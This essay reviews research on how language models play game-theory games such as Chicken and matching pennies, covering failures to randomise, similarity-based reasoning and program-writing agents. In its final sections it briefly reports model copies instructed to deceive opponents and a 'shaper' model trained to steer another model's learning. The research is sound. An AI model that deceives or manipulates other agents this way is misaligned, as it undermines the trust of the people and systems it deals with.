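Foster had three open-weight models, which anyone can download (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning), and three commercial models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash) play Goeree and Holt's version of matching pennies, in which Row wants to match. Row's prize for matching on Top was one, two or four times his prize for matching on the other action. In equilibrium, Row chooses Top half the time at every prize, while Column chooses Left 50% of the time at the smallest prize, 25% at the middle one and 12.5% at the largest.

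Foster started a new conversation for every decision, and varied the letters that named the actions and their order in the prompt. For each prize and role, Foster collected 1,440 replies from each open-weight model and 360 from each commercial model. These figures are for models that reasoned in writing before they answered.

Playing as Row, the six models chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies when Row's prize was highest, close to the 96% of human subjects who chose it. Playing as Column, most models chose Left less often when Row's prize first rose, but hardly changed when it rose again.

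At the lowest prize, the models nearly always took whichever action came first in the prompt, and Gemma did so in all 1,440 replies. They chose Top about half the time because Foster listed it first in half of the prompts, not because they were mixing. Two copies of Gemma given the same prompt would have made the same choice every time.

Foster read 68 replies from the games with the two higher prizes. In all 16 from Gemma, all 12 from Qwen and all 20 from Haiku as Column, the model calculated the equilibrium odds and then argued for a single action. One Gemma reply described equilibrium play as a coin flip, but chose Top on the grounds that it had to pick an action.

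That reply isn't a mistake on its own, because an indifferent player may pick either action. But the other replies pick the same action, so an opponent who has played a few copies of the model can predict what the next copy will do.

### Carrying them out

Foster's other task had no opponent. The prompt gave the probability of each action, from 1% to 99%, and the model only had to pick each action with its stated probability. When the two probabilities were unequal, Haiku, Gemini, Gemma and Qwen chose the likelier action every time, and GPT-6 Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 replies. Reasoning before answering raised Qwen's average error from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points.

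If the same thing happened in Chicken, a model told to go Straight 10% of the time would always swerve. Two such models would get 0 each, which is better than the expected payoff of −0.1 in the mixed equilibrium, but anyone who knew about the habit could go Straight and win. The habit also prevents crashes only while Swerve is the more likely action. If the payoff for swerving alone were −9.5 instead of −1, the equilibrium probability of going Straight would be two thirds, and two models that always took the more likely action would crash every time.

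Showing the models their own earlier choices didn't fix this. Over ten decisions at 50–50, five of the six models switched actions 80% to 99% of the time, while a fair coin would switch about half the time. When one action had a probability of one third, Gemma chose it exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences. Chance would produce about 12 such sequences. In repeated Chicken, an opponent could count how often Gemma had gone Straight and safely go Straight once Gemma had reached its usual number.

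Foster then offered the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. They could decide whether to use it and how to use the result. The table gives average errors in percentage points. Its fourth column shows how often each model used the tool in matching pennies after Row's prize had risen.

| Model | Given odds, no tool | Given odds, with tool | Used tool in the game | Error in the game, with tool |
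|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | nearly always | 2.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 85% | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 38% (highest prize) | 12.0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 62% | 8.5 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 94% | 5.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 7% | 19.1 |

With the tool, every model matched the odds it was given to within about sampling error. But in the game, the models had to choose their own odds, and some stopped using the tool when the prize was large. Gemma used it in 98% of decisions at the lowest prize and 7% at the higher ones. Foster estimates that an opponent who had studied past replies could still earn 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the models, but not measurably more against Haiku or Luna.

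Someone who wants a model to go Straight 10% of the time should therefore give it both that percentage and the tool, as Foster also advises. A model given only the tool may choose a move without using it.

### What models say they would do in Chicken

Kundu and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B on Chicken with the standard payoffs. The models gave a percentage for each action and were told that the game would draw their action from those percentages. The researchers collected ten replies for each condition. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, most models put about 90% on Swerve, as in the mixed equilibrium.

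In the other conditions, the prompt gave a score for how similar the other agent's decision-making was to the model's own, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and said that the other agent could see the score too. Almost any score made the models swerve more, and usually they said they would always swerve.

That is a bigger change than the formula for a similarity equilibrium predicts. At 10% similarity, a driver should still go Straight about 8% of the time. The models answered more like drivers who can't randomise. For those drivers, mutual swerving is stable from a similarity of about 9%, just below the lowest positive similarity score in the experiment.

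Claude was an exception, with between 70% and 90% on Swerve at scores below 80%. Two other exceptions appeared at a score of 0%, where Gemini's figure dropped to 70% and Gemma's to zero, which means that Gemma always went Straight. (With only ten replies, Gemini's 70% could come from seven that always swerve and three that never do.)

According to Kundu and colleagues, the reasoning behind this is that a driver who is completely different from her opponent can go Straight without fear that the opponent will do the same. But this takes 0% similarity to mean that the opponent does the opposite, whereas in the formula it means that the two choices are independent. It also leaves out that the opponent has read the same number. If two copies of Gemma were told they were 0% similar, both would go Straight and get −10.

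### From stated odds to actual moves

The 90% figure comes from a question that asked the models for odds, and the game would have done the randomising for them. Foster's results suggest that most of them would swerve every time if they had to name a single move.

In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) paired ten open-weight models from four families in single rounds of Chicken and recorded their moves, with 300 runs for each pairing. Granite4.1 8B went Straight in 96% of its rounds, while the 3B and 30B models from the same family never did.

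The models that always swerved also scored higher. On a scale from 0 to 100, Granite4.1 3B scored 87.5, the highest of the ten, and the 30B version scored 87.3. The 8B version came last with 69.6. In the mixed equilibrium, swerving and going Straight have the same expected payoff, so the gap suggests that these models went Straight too often as a group. Always swerving worked well because the opponents went Straight so often. Against nine models that always swerved, a model using that strategy would have scored lower than the 8B version.

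The Granite results also show that a shared maker and a similar name are poor evidence of how another model will drive.

### Remembered or worked out?

Wikipedia's article on Chicken has included the standard payoffs, for which the textbook answer is to swerve with 90% probability. A model that gives this answer may have calculated it or reproduced it from its training data.

There is some evidence that the models have memorized the usual payoffs. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Kundu and colleagues removed the numbers and gave the models only each player's ranking of the four outcomes. In their written reasoning, the models put numbers back in, usually the familiar ones or a rescaled version of them.

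However, the models can also calculate. In the sampled replies from Foster's game, they worked out the equilibrium odds when the prize was not the usual one. When Kundu and colleagues raised the reward for mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, several models began to cooperate at lower similarity scores, as the formula predicts.

They didn't vary the payoffs in Chicken, so the models may have either remembered or calculated that result. The high-prize payoffs would be an easy test, because a model that remembers would still answer 90% Swerve, while one that calculates would answer 75%. Raising only one driver's prize would be a harder test. That driver should still go Straight 10% of the time and the other should go Straight 25% of the time, but Foster's models would probably have the driver with the bigger prize go Straight.

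### Two copies of the same model

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models against copies of themselves. Two were commercial models (Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna), and eleven were open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Each model was told that the other player was the same model. Each game was a single round without communication, in which each copy stated its probability of choosing each action. The games had between two and ten actions, and each model played each game 12 to 30 times.

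A score of 0 means the two copies together earned as much as in the worst equilibrium that treats both players alike. A score of 1 means the best possible joint payoff, and a score of −1 means the worst. In Chicken, the open-weight models scored between −0.21 and 0.76, with most near zero. Only the two commercial models had strongly positive scores throughout.

A score just below zero can still mean a large loss in Chicken, because the large crash penalty stretches the lower half of the scale. With the standard payoffs, two copies that each went Straight 30% of the time would score −0.08, but each would lose 0.9 per game, nine times the equilibrium loss. Two copies that each went Straight 5% of the time would score 0.75. The positive scores are therefore informative, but the slightly negative ones could come from anything between good play and quite dangerous play.

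Several open-weight models did much worse in the anti-coordination games, where both players gain by choosing different actions. Gemma 3 12B, for example, scored below −0.5 there but 0.76 in Chicken. The most likely explanation is that its two copies tend to choose the same action, which is a good result in Chicken if both swerve but nearly the worst result in a game that rewards different actions.

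Sinishaw and colleagues attribute the failures to the copies having no player number or other signal to break the tie. But they also report querying the two copies "as Players 1 and 2". If the prompt included those labels, the copies could have used them to break the tie, with Player 1 going Straight and Player 2 swerving.

They don't print the prompt, but their scores are some evidence of what it said. Suppose each player gets 1 if the choices differ and 0 if they match. Copies with nothing to tell them apart match least often if they choose evenly among all the actions. Choosing evenly is also the only equilibrium that treats both players alike, so such copies can't average more than 0 on this scale, however many actions there are.

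GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86. If the payoffs were roughly of this kind, something must have distinguished its two copies, perhaps player numbers or a payoff table that showed one of them as the row player. The open-weight models may then have had the same clue and failed to use it. The high anti-coordination scores would also be evidence that copies can follow a shared convention about labels, not that they can coordinate without labels.

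Kundu and colleagues did number the players in their prompt, and added that the number might become relevant. Their models mostly swerved anyway. With the standard payoffs, they lose nothing by swerving, but with the high prize, copies that used their numbers would average 1 each instead of at most 1/12. None of these studies tested numbered players with the high prize.

### Do models follow CDT or EDT?

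EDT recommends swerving when the similarity score is high, but swerving then is weak evidence that a model follows EDT. A driver who follows CDT also swerves if she thinks the other driver is more than 10% likely to go Straight, and a driver who is merely cautious swerves too. The Prisoner's Dilemma distinguishes the theories better, because a player who follows CDT defects however similar the other player is.

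Kundu and colleagues tested nine models on the Prisoner's Dilemma. Six always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, completing the switch between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. In Chicken, however, it followed the general shift towards swerving. The other two models fit neither theory. GPT-4o mixed the two actions at every score, while Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity (70% of the time) and never at 100%. In one reply at 100%, it wrote that two identical reasoners would both see that defecting was better and would both defect.

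Another language model classified the written reasoning and found arguments like Hofstadter's in up to 96% of replies when similarity was high. It rarely found concern for the players' combined payoff, so the models seem to have cooperated for their own benefit.

Kundu and colleagues cite an evaluation by Anthropic, which makes Claude, in which more capable models held attitudes more favourable to EDT. They credit an earlier study by Oesterheld and others with first finding this pattern. Both findings concern what models say about decision problems, so they may not predict how a model plays Chicken.

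Another of their tests suggests that some models respond to the word "similar" more than to evidence. They told the models that the score came from comparing two random sequences of coin tosses or die rolls, which are unrelated to how either player decides. Someone who followed EDT would ignore such a score completely. Gemini and Claude cooperated as if the score were informative. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored it, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when it was 100%.

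In Chicken, an opponent could easily exploit this by showing a model a made-up similarity score, waiting for it to swerve, and going Straight.

### Models that learn from playing

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of small models on repeated Chicken, whereas the models in the studies above didn't learn from one game to the next. Both models in a pair started as Gemma 2 2B and saw only the rules and the previous round's moves. After every 20 rounds, a training algorithm adjusted each model to earn more.

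In each of ten training runs, the two models began as equals and settled on one of the two pure equilibria, in which one model wins by driving straight while the other swerves. Two separate populations of drivers settle in much the same way.

Garcia Segura and colleagues then replaced one of the two models with a "shaper". The models played five blocks of 20 rounds, and the shaper received a running count of past outcomes across the blocks. The algorithm adjusted the shaper only after the fifth block, to maximise its total payoff over all five, whereas its opponent was adjusted after every block. The shaper could therefore learn which behaviour would train the other model to give way, and it steered its opponent towards an equilibrium that favoured the shaper.

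Shaping resembles moving first, although the players choose simultaneously in every round. The shaper changes more slowly, so the other model adapts to it. The shaper's advantage depends on the other model still learning and treating the shaper as a fixed part of its environment.

### Models that write the programs

A language model could also write a program to play Chicken for it. The program could call a random-number generator, which would solve the problem of mixing strategies. If each player's program could read the other's, program equilibria would also be possible.

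Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, studied models that read and write such programs, though not for Chicken. They began with 239 existing programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked each model whether a given program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the names of the strategies. It was still right 84% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it wasn't just recognising famous strategies by name. Models made more mistakes with programs that used random numbers.

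An accuracy of 88% would be slightly too low for Chicken. Suppose a model reads the other driver's program, concludes that it will swerve, and is right 88% of the time. Going Straight is then worth 0.88 − 1.2 = −0.32, and swerving is worth −0.12. For going Straight to be at least as good as swerving, the model needs to be right at least 90% of the time with the standard payoffs, or 75% with the high prize.

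Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each pair wrote new programs ten times, with each copy seeing its opponent's previous program and the results so far. The researchers told some copies simply to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped.

The programs inspected each other's code most in the first round of writing. After that they relied increasingly on the history of play. They became simpler in the Prisoner's Dilemma, ending up as variants of tit for tat, and more complicated in a game about collecting coins on a grid. One of the deceptive copies wrote a program that tried each possible move, simulated the opponent's reply and chose the move with the best result.

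Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner caution that writing about strategy in the training data may have influenced the programs. This is a particular concern with tit for tat, the best-known strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Tit for tat would also be little help in a single game of Chicken, where there are no earlier moves to respond to and a program can use only the other program's text.
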